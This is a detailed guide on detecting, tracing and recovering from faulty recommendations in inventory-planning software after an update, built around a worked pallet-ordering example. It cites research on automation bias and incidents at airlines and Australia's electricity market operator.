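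## Detecting a plausible but wrong recommendation in daily planning

An experienced planner would not be surprised by either the eight-pallet order from the new forecasting model or the 13-pallet order from the faulty connector. The old version of the distributor's tool would sometimes recommend orders of these sizes too. With a steady forecast, each order roughly replaces the previous week's sales, which vary with a standard deviation of 150 cases. About one correct order in six would therefore be for eight pallets or fewer, and about one in 20 for 13 or more.

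The tool's explanation is little help because it uses the same figures as the order. A planner can check each step from a forecast of 960 cases and a claimed error of 100 to an order of eight pallets, and find them all correct. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Explanations don't reliably prevent this and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

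Alerts can have the same weakness. Suppose the tool warns the distributor when it projects that stock will run out. It calculates future stock from its own forecast, so after the eight-pallet order it projects 280 cases left at the end of the two weeks and gives no warning. The planner may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the order is fine. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of older automated systems, for example in aviation, found that people both acted on wrong advice and overlooked problems that the system had failed to flag.

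### Seven checks on the two faulty orders

For these checks, assume that customers still buy 1,000 cases a week and that the supplier's 300 cases really are on their way.

The quickest check is to compare the recommendation with the last plan made from similar inputs. Suppose the distributor also had about 1,400 cases on hand and in transit six weeks ago, with similar recent sales, and the tool recommended ten pallets. The planner would have a reason to question a recommendation of eight. But this check would not catch the 13-pallet order. The tool wrongly shows a stock of 1,100 cases, so the order matches plans from earlier weeks when the stock really was 1,100 and 13 pallets was right.

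Next, the planner can calculate a simple baseline from data that haven't passed through the tool:

baseline need = 2 × average weekly sales + 350 − stock on hand and in transit

If the planner takes sales from invoices and stock from the warehouse's and supplier's own records, the result is 2,000 + 350 − 1,400 = 950 cases, or ten pallets. The 350 cases are the old safety margin, rounded. A result of 950 cases casts doubt on both faulty orders.

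Averaging sales over more weeks makes the baseline less sensitive to chance but slower to respond to real changes. Chance alone would put an eight-week baseline at least two pallets away from a correct ten-pallet order about one week in six, compared with about one week in 100 for a 26-week baseline. If weekly demand fell by 200 cases, however, the 26-week average would have dropped by only about 31 cases after four weeks.

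The third check is on physical limits and totals. Both orders consist of whole pallets and fit on a lorry, so they pass the limits. The connector fault shows up in the totals, because the stock calculated from last week's stock, order and sales is 300 cases higher than the tool's count. Other planners have similar totals to check. In an energy schedule, for example, planned supply has to match expected load, and in a crew roster the hours have to cover every shift.

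The fourth check uses quantities the planner can calculate from the plan. The most useful one here is spare stock, the stock available for the two weeks minus two weeks' average demand. The table uses average sales from invoices and actual stock.

| Quantity | Ordinary order | Eight-pallet order | 13-pallet order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, cases a week | 1,000 | 960 (−4%) | 1,000 (no change) |
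| Order, cases | 1,000 | 800 (−20%) | 1,300 (+30%) |
| Stock available, in weeks of sales | 2.4 | 2.2 (−8%) | 2.7 (+13%) |
| Spare stock, cases | 400 | 200 (−50%) | 700 (+75%) |

Spare stock halves after the first fault, although the forecast changes by only 4%. The percentage change is larger because spare stock excludes the 2,000 cases the distributor expects to sell. But the planner has to calculate it from independent figures. With the tool's own forecast, the eight-pallet order would leave 280 spare cases, which looks less alarming. With the tool's stock count, the 13-pallet order would leave exactly 400, the usual amount.

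The fifth check is to change one input in a test copy of the plan and see whether the order responds sensibly. If the planner lowers the service level from 95% to 50%, the tool orders only enough for expected demand, without a safety margin. The order falls from ten pallets to six with the old model and from eight to six with the new one. Rounding exaggerates the difference, but the weaker response suggests that the new model adds a smaller margin. The faulty connector passes this check because the order still falls by the usual four pallets, from 13 to nine. To expose the fault, the planner would have to add a dummy shipment of 100 cases labelled "dispatched" to test data and notice that the order stays at 13.

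The sixth check is for the same shift across many products. In an ordinary week, about as many orders rise as fall. If the new model affected all 250 products in the same way, about three-quarters of orders would fall in the week of the update and about one in eight would rise. Such a shift is only a clue to the cause, but counting rises and falls by supplier as well can point to the connector, which drops only shipments labelled "dispatched".

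Finally, the planner can ask someone with local knowledge a specific question. "Is anything on its way to us?" works better than "Do 13 pallets look right?" because the warehouse manager can answer it without judging the tool. For the eight-pallet order, the planner could ask the sales team whether any customer has been buying less.

It also helps to ask for another person's view before mentioning the tool's recommendation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article on research into medical advice from language models, reports that both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when the model's explanation came first. A planner working alone can write down a rough order before opening the tool.

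### Where to set an alert limit

Nobody can run seven checks by hand on 250 products every week, so the distributor needs alerts that identify suspicious orders. A simple alert flags any order that differs by more than 25% from the usual 1,000 cases. It would catch the 1,300-case order but miss the 800-case one, which is more harmful. The smaller order raises the risk of running out from about 3% to 17%, while the larger one only leaves the distributor with 300 extra cases to store.

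A tighter limit is the obvious remedy, but it creates a lot of work. The table assumes that all 250 products resemble the one in the example and have steady forecasts. The spare-stock alert uses a 26-week sales average and an independent stock count.

| Alert | 800-case order | 1,300-case order | False alarms a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order more than 25% from usual | Missed | Caught | About 25 |
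| Order 20% or more from usual | Caught | Caught | About 80 |
| Spare stock below 250 or above 550 cases | Caught about four times in five | Caught | About 6 |

The alert on spare stock raises fewer false alarms because ordinary changes in sales barely affect it. If customers buy 200 extra cases one week, the stock falls by 200 and the next order rises by about as much, so the two changes cancel out. Seasonal products would cause more false alarms than the table shows, and the distributor may need separate limits for them. If the tool exports its own estimate of its forecast error, an alert on a sudden change in that figure is even simpler.

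The distributor should set the alert limits from a period in which it trusted the software, and then keep them fixed. If the alert instead compares each order with the average of recent weeks, a lasting fault gradually shifts that average. After a few months with the faulty model, a spare stock of 200 cases would no longer trigger the alert.

### How often people accept wrong advice

An alert helps only if the planner then finds the error. The experiments on this involve doctors, people who study images and paid data checkers. None involve planners whose software has just changed, but some test the same kind of judgment.

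Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. The researchers presented the figures as AI output but had prepared them themselves and planted errors. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Both of the distributor's faulty orders are closer to this kind, since a planner has to know what the claimed error does, or which shipments should count as stock.

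Wrong AI suggestions can mislead doctors even in their own field. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%.

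Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians who received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received none with errors. The errors lowered the average score even though the physicians were free to ignore the model. About 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

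Other experiments found much smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases in a pathology study. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make the errors worse. There were too few cases to be sure of either result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a rate of 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% in a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have protected them. The experiment also tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they missed a problem the system failed to flag.

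Some of the alarming results may come from participants who had little reason to care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none used experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that found bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies paid online workers to do tasks in which they had no stake. But expertise may not be enough to prevent the bias, since the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task. Planners' expertise probably helps most when the error is a kind they know, and a smaller claimed error after an update may not be.

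*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of two cues meant to make people more careful. In it, 72 physicians evaluated six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw both cues, the trial can't show which one helped. The traffic light resembles the distributor's baseline because both use a separate source to show the reviewer which cases deserve attention.

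Paying people for accuracy has had mixed effects. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, perhaps because it was small or seemed out of reach. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), monetary stakes made people override AI advice more often and improved their accuracy. But with or without stakes, people who received AI advice were much less willing to admit that they didn't know the answer. A planning screen that offers only "accept" and "change" gives planners no way to say they are unsure, so the distributor could add a third choice that holds the order until someone has checked it.

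### When overrides help and when they do harm

Planners who come to distrust the tool after an update may do more damage than the update itself. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies whose planners could change their software's figures. On average, the changes improved accuracy in three of the companies. Large changes tended to help more, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Planners who raised a forecast were much less likely to improve it than those who lowered one, and they more often moved it in the wrong direction, which suggests optimism about sales.

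*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier paper on the same four companies, reports that the three manufacturers, which forecast monthly, changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. The retailer, which forecast weekly, changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. The paper also mentions experiments in which people saw false patterns in random variation and adjusted forecasts without any extra information. In one experiment, they kept doing so even though the screen showed that it was costing them money.

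Newer studies also find that planners' adjustments often fail to improve forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022), in *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting*, studied how planners changed AI forecasts, using data on 30 million forecasts for a large European grocery retailer, according to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*. Planners changed about 5% of the forecasts, and only half of the changes were improvements. They tended to add an allowance for weather or discounts that the software had already included. An update can cause the same double counting if the new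 model includes something that the old one missed and planners keep correcting for it.

Planners may also react differently because the new software is called AI. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. In the laboratory, the label "AI" alone had no significant effect, but planners at the retailer made larger changes to the AI forecasts. In both settings, planners reacted more strongly to a poor forecast when it came from AI, and they adjusted less as the forecasts improved.

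The field result is harder to interpret than the laboratory one because the retailer changed the software as well as the label. The study is still somewhat reassuring, since it suggests that planners notice when forecasts get better or worse. But they can react only to errors they can see, and the distributor's planner won't see the harm from a smaller claimed error until a product runs out.

John Aloysius, one of the study's co-authors, recommends that people step in only when they know about a special event that the system doesn't, such as a supplier strike. This is a good rule when the software works, but applied strictly, it would let the eight-pallet order through because no special event has occurred. Planners also need to be able to step in when a recommendation conflicts with independent records. Raising the forecast from 960 to 1,000 on a hunch would be a small upward change, the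 kind that performed worst in the research. The same change is much easier to defend when 26 weeks of invoices average 1,000 and the software changed on Monday, although these studies didn't test such corrections separately.

The planner can use costs to help decide how sure to be that the new model is wrong before overriding it. Assume again that a missed sale costs 5 dollars and a leftover case 20 cents. Raising the order from eight pallets to ten saves the distributor about 50 dollars on average if demand hasn't changed, but wastes about 33 dollars if the new model is right that demand is lower and steadier. The override therefore pays if the chance that the new model is wrong exceeds about 40%. Adding one pallet instead of two saves 43 dollars or wastes 14, so it pays if that chance exceeds about 25%.

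An alert alone rarely justifies changing an order. If the distributor gets six false alarms and one real one in a week, a flagged order has a one in seven chance of being wrong. Overriding all seven would lose money, even if each override added just one pallet. The planner should respond to an alert by running the other checks, and change the order only if they also indicate a mistake.

### Trust that planners learned on the old version

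Experienced planners learn where the tool tends to be wrong and check those cases most closely. An update can make this knowledge misleading, even if the new version is more accurate.

Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game. Workers labeled objects as defective or not with the help of an AI called Marvin, whose recommendations were initially right 80% of the time. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but had a cost. Workers gradually learned which objects Marvin got wrong. The researchers then replaced Marvin with a more accurate version. Some groups got an update that kept the error pattern they had learned, and their results improved. When the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right, workers' results got worse,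 even though the AI was more accurate.

The same thing could happen to the distributor. Suppose the old model gets 25 of the 250 weekly orders wrong, all of them for promotions. The planner knows this and calculates every promotion by hand, so no wrong order reaches a supplier. The new model gets only 15 wrong, which raises the tool's accuracy from 90% to 94%, but they are ordinary orders. If the planner still checks only promotions, all 15 wrong orders go to suppliers.

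In the game, performance recovered after the disruption as workers learned the new pattern. Planners would probably recover more slowly, because the distributor waits two weeks to find out whether an order was large enough, and even then a shortage may be bad luck. The game's "compute" option also always gave the right answer, unlike any planner's own calculation.

Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates in three high-stakes fields. Training a model on more data improved its performance, but the new version could be surprisingly incompatible with the old one. Even a routine improvement may therefore make the planners' habits invalid. The distributor can show the date of each update on the planning screen and, for the first few weeks afterwards, add a random sample of ordinary orders to the ones that planners check.

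### The time and authority that the checks need

If all seven checks take ten minutes per product, checking 250 products takes about 42 hours a week, more than a full-time job. Once someone has set up a spreadsheet and linked it to independent data, it can do most of the first four checks, and the comparison across products, in a few minutes. If it flags ten products, the planner needs less than two hours for the remaining checks on them. Checking will take longer in the first weeks after an update.

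Those two hours have to fit between the tool's recommendation and the supplier's deadline. If the tool finishes at 11:30 and the supplier stops taking orders at noon, the planner will in practice accept whatever the tool recommends. The distributor can run the tool earlier, or agree in advance on a fallback order that the planner may place while a check is still unfinished.

The planner also needs the authority to hold a flagged order without first persuading a manager. Someone has to be responsible for calling the supplier, the warehouse and the vendor. For large orders, the distributor may want a second person to approve an override, since overrides can be wrong too. That person should see the baseline and the independent records as well as the tool's explanation.

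The effort each choice takes can affect the decision. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, some participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was no worse. If the distributor's planners have to fill in a form to override but can accept with one click, they will probably let more faulty orders through. A fairer rule is to ask for one line of explanation for every flagged order, whether the planner accepts or changes it.

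The distributor can also measure how well its planners catch wrong recommendations. Every few months, it could add ten to a training copy of the week's plan, some with a smaller claimed error and others with missing shipments, and count how many the planners find. Ten cases give only a rough figure. If the planners find six, the true rate could be between about 26% and 88%, so it makes sense to combine the results of several rounds before changing the process.

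## Finding the cause and choosing which plan to use

The distributor's planner will often have to place an order before anyone knows why the recommendation looks wrong. For example, the supplier might stop taking orders at noon when finding the cause will take three days.

### Choosing a plan before the deadline

| Plan | Best reason to use it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Last accepted plan | It is ready, and someone has already checked it | Demand or stock has changed since then |
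| Simple rule, such as average sales plus a fixed margin | It takes minutes and needs few inputs | It ignores promotions, seasons and limits that several products share |
| Manual plan | The planner can use reliable records and local knowledge | It is slow for many products, and people make mistakes under pressure |
| Old version of the tool | It handles the whole problem, and the distributor has approved it | The vendor may have withdrawn it, or it can't read the current data |
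| New recommendation, with limits | It uses the latest data, and the limits block large errors | Errors within the limits get through |

The choice depends on how much time is left and which mistake costs more. With ten minutes left, the planner can realistically use only last week's order or the simple rule. If demand hasn't changed, ordering either 8 or 13 pallets costs the distributor about 50 dollars more on average than ordering 10, at the earlier costs of 5 dollars for a missed sale and 20 cents for a leftover case. For a single product, the planner can repeat last week's order of 10 pallets and look for the cause later. But a fault that affects all 250 products this way costs about 12,500 dollars a week, so restoring the old version is worth a day's work. With fresh food, the larger order could be the more expensive mistake because the distributor has to throw away whatever doesn't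 sell.

Limiting the new recommendation makes sense when the new version has something the planner needs, such as data on this week's promotion. Suppose the distributor lets the order differ from the simple rule's ten pallets by at most one. The eight-pallet order then becomes nine, which lowers the risk of running out from 17% to 8%, and the 13-pallet order becomes 11.

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which decides every five minutes how much each power station should produce, has used several of these substitutes. On 5 February 2025, live measurements from several facilities in Western Australia dropped out and distorted a forecast. According to AEMO's *Affected Dispatch Interval Report* (2025), the operator replaced the runs for 10:10, 10:15 and 10:20 with the one from 10:05, and corrected the input file for 10:30 and 10:35. A month later, its forecasting systems for wind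 and solar farms failed from 4 p.m. until about 9:40 the next morning. WattClarity's *AWEFS and ASEFS dispatch availability forecast outage on 11 March, 2025* (2025) reports that the plants' live measurements filled the gap. This works for very short periods, because a wind farm will probably produce about as much in five minutes as it does now, but it wouldn't work for planning next week's generation.

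### Manual fallbacks at two airlines

On 26 January 2023, two Alaska Airlines jets leaving Seattle for Hawaii scraped their tails on the runway within six minutes. AviationPros' *After Alaska Airlines Planes Bump Runway, a Scramble to 'Pull the Plug'* reports that a bug in a vendor's software update had made the planes appear 20,000 to 30,000 pounds lighter than they were. The pilots therefore used too little thrust and raised the nose too early. The director of operations stopped all departures. His team turned off the automatic data feed to the cockpit, had crews request the figures manually, and checked the calculation. Flights resumed after 22 minutes, and the permanent repair took about five hours.

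Thirty of the airline's 727 flights that day took off with wrong data. The airline and the pilots' union each concluded that the two jets had stayed well within safety limits. To restart, the airline had to bypass the faulty part and check that the rest worked, but it didn't have to understand the bug first.

A manual fallback also has to cover every day the fault lasts. AAIB (2021), a report by the UK's air accident investigators, describes an upgraded check-in system that treated women with the title "Miss" as children and gave them a child's standard weight. Staff noticed this on 10 July 2020 and began correcting bookings by hand. A week later, programmers added an automatic correction, but it worked only on passengers who hadn't yet checked in. The staff making manual corrections didn't work at the weekend, and online check-in for Tuesday's flights opened early on Monday, so passengers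 could check in before staff had corrected their bookings.

On Tuesday 21 July, three flights left with wrong load sheets. One plane was 1,244 kg heavier than its load sheet showed. The captain had noticed that the sheet listed 65 children instead of the expected 29, but found the number plausible because passengers had been changing their plans at short notice. The error did not make the take-off unsafe.

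### Tracing the cause

Once today's order is settled, the distributor can look for the cause.

1. Save the source records, settings, intermediate values, recommendation and version numbers before anyone repairs or reruns anything.
2. Repeat the run without changing anything, to measure random variation.
3. Restore one component at a time and keep everything else fixed.
4. Compare the intermediate values of the runs, from the stock count to the order.
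5. Send the vendor the smallest case that still shows the fault.

The repeated run should first reproduce the recorded order. Before changing anything, *Factory-simulator* (2026), which uses a simulated factory to test purchasing and production decisions, rebuilt six recorded planning inputs exactly and confirmed that the original programs gave the same purchases. If the distributor can't reproduce the eight pallets, its saved case is probably missing something, such as the date or a default value.

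Random variation can come from the code around an optimiser as well as from the optimiser itself. Gurobi warns that some ways of storing data, such as sets in the programming language Python, can change the order of a problem's variables between runs of the same code and data. Some faults also depend on how busy the system is. The Alaska Airlines bug appeared only when many aircraft used the software at once, so rerunning one flight's figures on a quiet system might not have reproduced it.

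The distributor can use intermediate values to decide which component to restore first. For the eight-pallet order, the stock count matches the source records and the forecast is the first value that differs. For the 13-pallet order, the stock count is already wrong. Other measurements can also help find the cause. Anthropic believes that the bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning also led to separate complaints that usage limits ran out too fast, because the software could no longer reuse stored text. A sudden doubling in a planning tool's run time may be a similar clue.

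### Two faults in an ordinary order

Suppose one update introduces both the new forecasting model and the faulty connector. The table shows the order for each combination of model and connector, calculated from the same source records.

| | Old feed, counts 1,400 cases | New feed, counts 1,100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, target 2,349 cases | 1,000 cases | 1,300 cases |
| New model, target 2,153 cases | 800 cases | 1,100 cases |

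The new model lowers the order by 200 cases and the new feed raises it by 300, so together they raise it by only 100. A planner who compares the totals before and after the update sees the order rise from 10 pallets to 11, which is an ordinary weekly change. The spare-stock alert doesn't go off either, because the distributor has 1,400 + 1,100 − 2,000 = 500 spare cases, which is between the alert limits of 250 and 550.

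If both faults persist and customers buy the expected 1,000 cases, the distributor has 1,500 cases a week later. The tool counts 1,200 of them and recommends ten pallets, as usual. The distributor's risk of running out is about 1%, slightly lower than before the update.

This changes when the vendor repairs only the connector. If the repair comes before the first order, the tool recommends eight pallets. If it comes a week later, the tool counts all 1,500 cases and recommends seven. Either way, the distributor has 2,200 cases for two weeks, and its risk of running out rises to 17%. The seven-pallet order is especially easy to mistake for a correct one, because it would be the right order after the repair if the connector had been the only fault.

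The two faults can also mislead the investigation. Restoring only the old feed changes the order from 1,100 cases to 800, and restoring only the old model changes it to 1,300. Both results are further from the normal 1,000 than the original 1,100, so someone who expects the right repair to bring the order back to normal could conclude that neither component is at fault. Comparing intermediate values avoids this mistake because it reveals both faults regardless of the final order. The stock count is 300 cases too low, and the claimed error has dropped by a third.

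*Component Replacement in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of studies that replace parts of AI systems, explains why an investigator needs all four combinations. Without the fourth, nobody can tell whether one component's effect depends on the other. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) measures this dependence, called the interaction, by subtracting the separate effects from the joint effect:

interaction = (1,100 − 1,000) − [(800 − 1,000) + (1,300 − 1,000)] = 0

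The distributor's two faults offset each other, but they don't interact. The model changes the target, the connector changes the stock count, and the ordering rule subtracts the stock count from the target.

Faults interact when their effects multiply. Suppose an update lowers the claimed error from 150 to 100 and also switches the service level to the fill-rate meaning, which lowers the service factor from 1.645 to 0.385. Before the update, the safety margin was 349 cases. The smaller error alone cuts it by 116 and the lower factor alone by 267, but together they cut it by 295, which is less than the sum of 383. The smaller error therefore accounts for 116 of the lost cases if the investigator changes it first, but only 27 if the investigator changes the factor first.

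*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by using the Shapley value to divide a drop in a model's performance among several simultaneous changes in its data. The Shapley value averages each change's effect over every possible order of the changes. *DAAF* (2026) uses a similar average for edits to AI agents. For the distributor, this averaging assigns 72 cases to the smaller error and 223 to the lower factor. It divides the total fairly, but the four separate results are more useful for deciding what to repair.

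Repairs to real systems can also have unexpected effects. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a program that captions photographs. One component lists what is in the picture, another writes possible captions, and a third picks the best. For one photograph, the list wrongly included a computer. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the writing component gave a low probability to a teddy bear with glasses and mentioned a person instead. *Beneath the Surface* reports on two changes to an AI agent for programming tasks. Each change alone lowered the agent's reliability score, from 69.9 to 69.1 and 68.0, but the two together raised it to 72.6.

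An update that changes five components has 32 possible combinations of old and new components. The vendor can start with 12 runs: the old version, the new version, the old version with each new component in turn, and the new version with each old component in turn. If changing a component has the same effect in both versions, that effect probably doesn't depend much on the other components.

### When the customer can't restore an old component

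Most customers can't reinstall last month's forecasting model, but they can often replace the current model's output. Nushi and colleagues used this approach on a captioning program. They paid online workers to correct one component's output by hand, then ran the rest of the program on the corrected version. Correcting the first, second and third components improved the captions by 18%, 3% and 27% respectively. The program's designers had wrongly assumed that improving the first component would help more than improving the last.

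The distributor can use the same method by copying the ordering rule into a spreadsheet. It enters either the old or new forecast and error, then either the tool's stock count or the supplier's and warehouse's own figures. The four combinations give the four orders in the table. The old forecast has to come from last week's records, so the result is approximate and becomes less reliable as the weeks pass.

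Rerunning a stored case gives a more exact answer because the distributor still has the old result. If the stored result was ten pallets and today's version gives eight every time it runs on last month's inputs, the effect of the update on that case is F(D₀, S, V₁) − F(D₀, S, V₀), or minus two pallets. A test of the connector has to start from the original source records.

The vendor may still have the old component and can run it if the distributor sends an example it can reproduce. For the connector, one product with one shipment of 300 cases labelled "dispatched" is enough. The distributor should include the date, settings, version numbers, expected and actual stock counts, and the number of runs that showed the fault. It should report the smaller claimed error separately. If it only complains that it expected 10 pallets and got 11, the vendor can reasonably reply that orders vary. Anthropic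 says users who sent feedback or posted specific, repeatable examples enabled it to find and fix the problems in Claude Code.

### A rollback in Australia's electricity market

At 11:30 on 10 August 2022, AEMO installed an update to the optimiser that schedules power stations in Australia's National Electricity Market. AEMO's *NEM Dispatch Engine* (2022) explains that the update was only supposed to prevent unacceptably long solving times. AEMO had tested it and an outside firm had certified the software, but none of the certification cases included a constraint with several shared formulas. For these constraints, the new code calculated only the first formula and used default values for the rest. In one constraint, a term that is normally close to zero became 1,100, which the constraint then multiplied by four.

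The optimiser scheduled almost five times the normal amount of some reserve services, and their prices rose to the market cap of 15,500 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour. AEMO had classified the update as "non-functional", meaning it shouldn't affect results, so it hadn't announced the update widely to its own staff. They took about 40 minutes to connect the problem with the update and had reversed it by 12:35.

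AEMO then ran the same inputs through the old version for all 13 affected five-minute periods. The results were equivalent to F(D₁, S, V₀), and AEMO corrected the prices by the end of the next day. An automatic rerun had already marked seven of the periods as resolved, but it had used the faulty version. A customer who relies on an automatic correction should therefore check which version produces it.

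The rollback couldn't reverse the error's earlier effects. The error had directly cut wind and solar output by about 1,000 megawatts, and several generators had changed their bids in response to the false prices. AEMO estimated that the extra energy and reserves would have cost about $200 million without the price corrections. The compensation fund for generators held just over $5 million. The fault lasted about an hour, and AER's *Determination and reasons* (2023), a ruling on compensation claims, came nine months later.

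### What a rollback can't restore

Restoring the old software may not be enough for the distributor if the update has converted the data. If the new version stores stock in pallets, the old version would read 14 pallets as 14 cases and recommend 24 pallets. The distributor also needs a copy of the data from before the conversion and a way to add the sales and deliveries since then.

Orders that the supplier has already accepted also affect later weeks. After an eight-pallet order and normal sales, the distributor has 1,200 cases, so the restored old version correctly recommends 12 pallets. A planner who expects ten might think the rollback has failed. The larger order arrives too late to help during the two weeks the eight-pallet order had to cover.

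Sales records from the faulty period can distort later forecasts. Suppose customers wanted 1,100 cases one week but stock ran out after 850, so the sales record shows 850. If the model forecasts the next week by averaging 850 with the 1,100 cases sold in that week a year earlier, it predicts 975 instead of 1,100. A year later, it will use the 850 again as the previous year's figure. The distributor should mark such weeks before the next retraining so that the vendor can exclude them or estimate the missing sales.

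### Returning to normal use

A vendor's repair is not enough reason to stop using a fallback. WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025) quotes the Australian Energy Market Operator's (AEMO's) account of a forecasting vendor's error on 19 August 2025. The vendor's forecasts showed that many wind and solar plants could not produce any power. Many plants kept generating, and at one point they produced about 1,700 megawatts more than planned, which pushed the grid's frequency outside its normal range for 19 minutes. The vendor withdrew all its forecasts, and AEMO's systems automatically switched to their own. The vendor immediately changed how it releases software, but AEMO kept using its own forecasts until it was satisfied that the vendor's no longer posed an increased risk.

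The distributor can set similar conditions:

- The repaired version gives the right order for the case that showed the fault, while the faulty version still gives the wrong one.
- The repaired version passes the fixed case set, which now includes that case and the four combinations of model and feed.
- Someone has corrected or marked the data from the faulty period.
- The distributor has renewed its approval for the components that changed.

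Even then, the distributor should keep calculating the simple rule alongside the tool for several weeks, especially if nobody found the cause. If a fault occurs at random in one week out of ten, there is a 66% chance of seeing four good weeks in a row while the fault is still there. It would take 29 good weeks to bring that chance below 5%. Rerunning stored cases is much quicker, provided the fault doesn't depend on live data or a busy system.

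The distributor should record when the update went live, when someone noticed the fault, which plan the planner used instead and who approved it. It should also record the versions involved, the evidence for the cause (or a note that nobody found one), any corrected data, and the date the fallback ended. A list of every order from the faulty period is also worth keeping, because the distributor may need it to claim compensation or to explain an odd week of sales before the next retraining.
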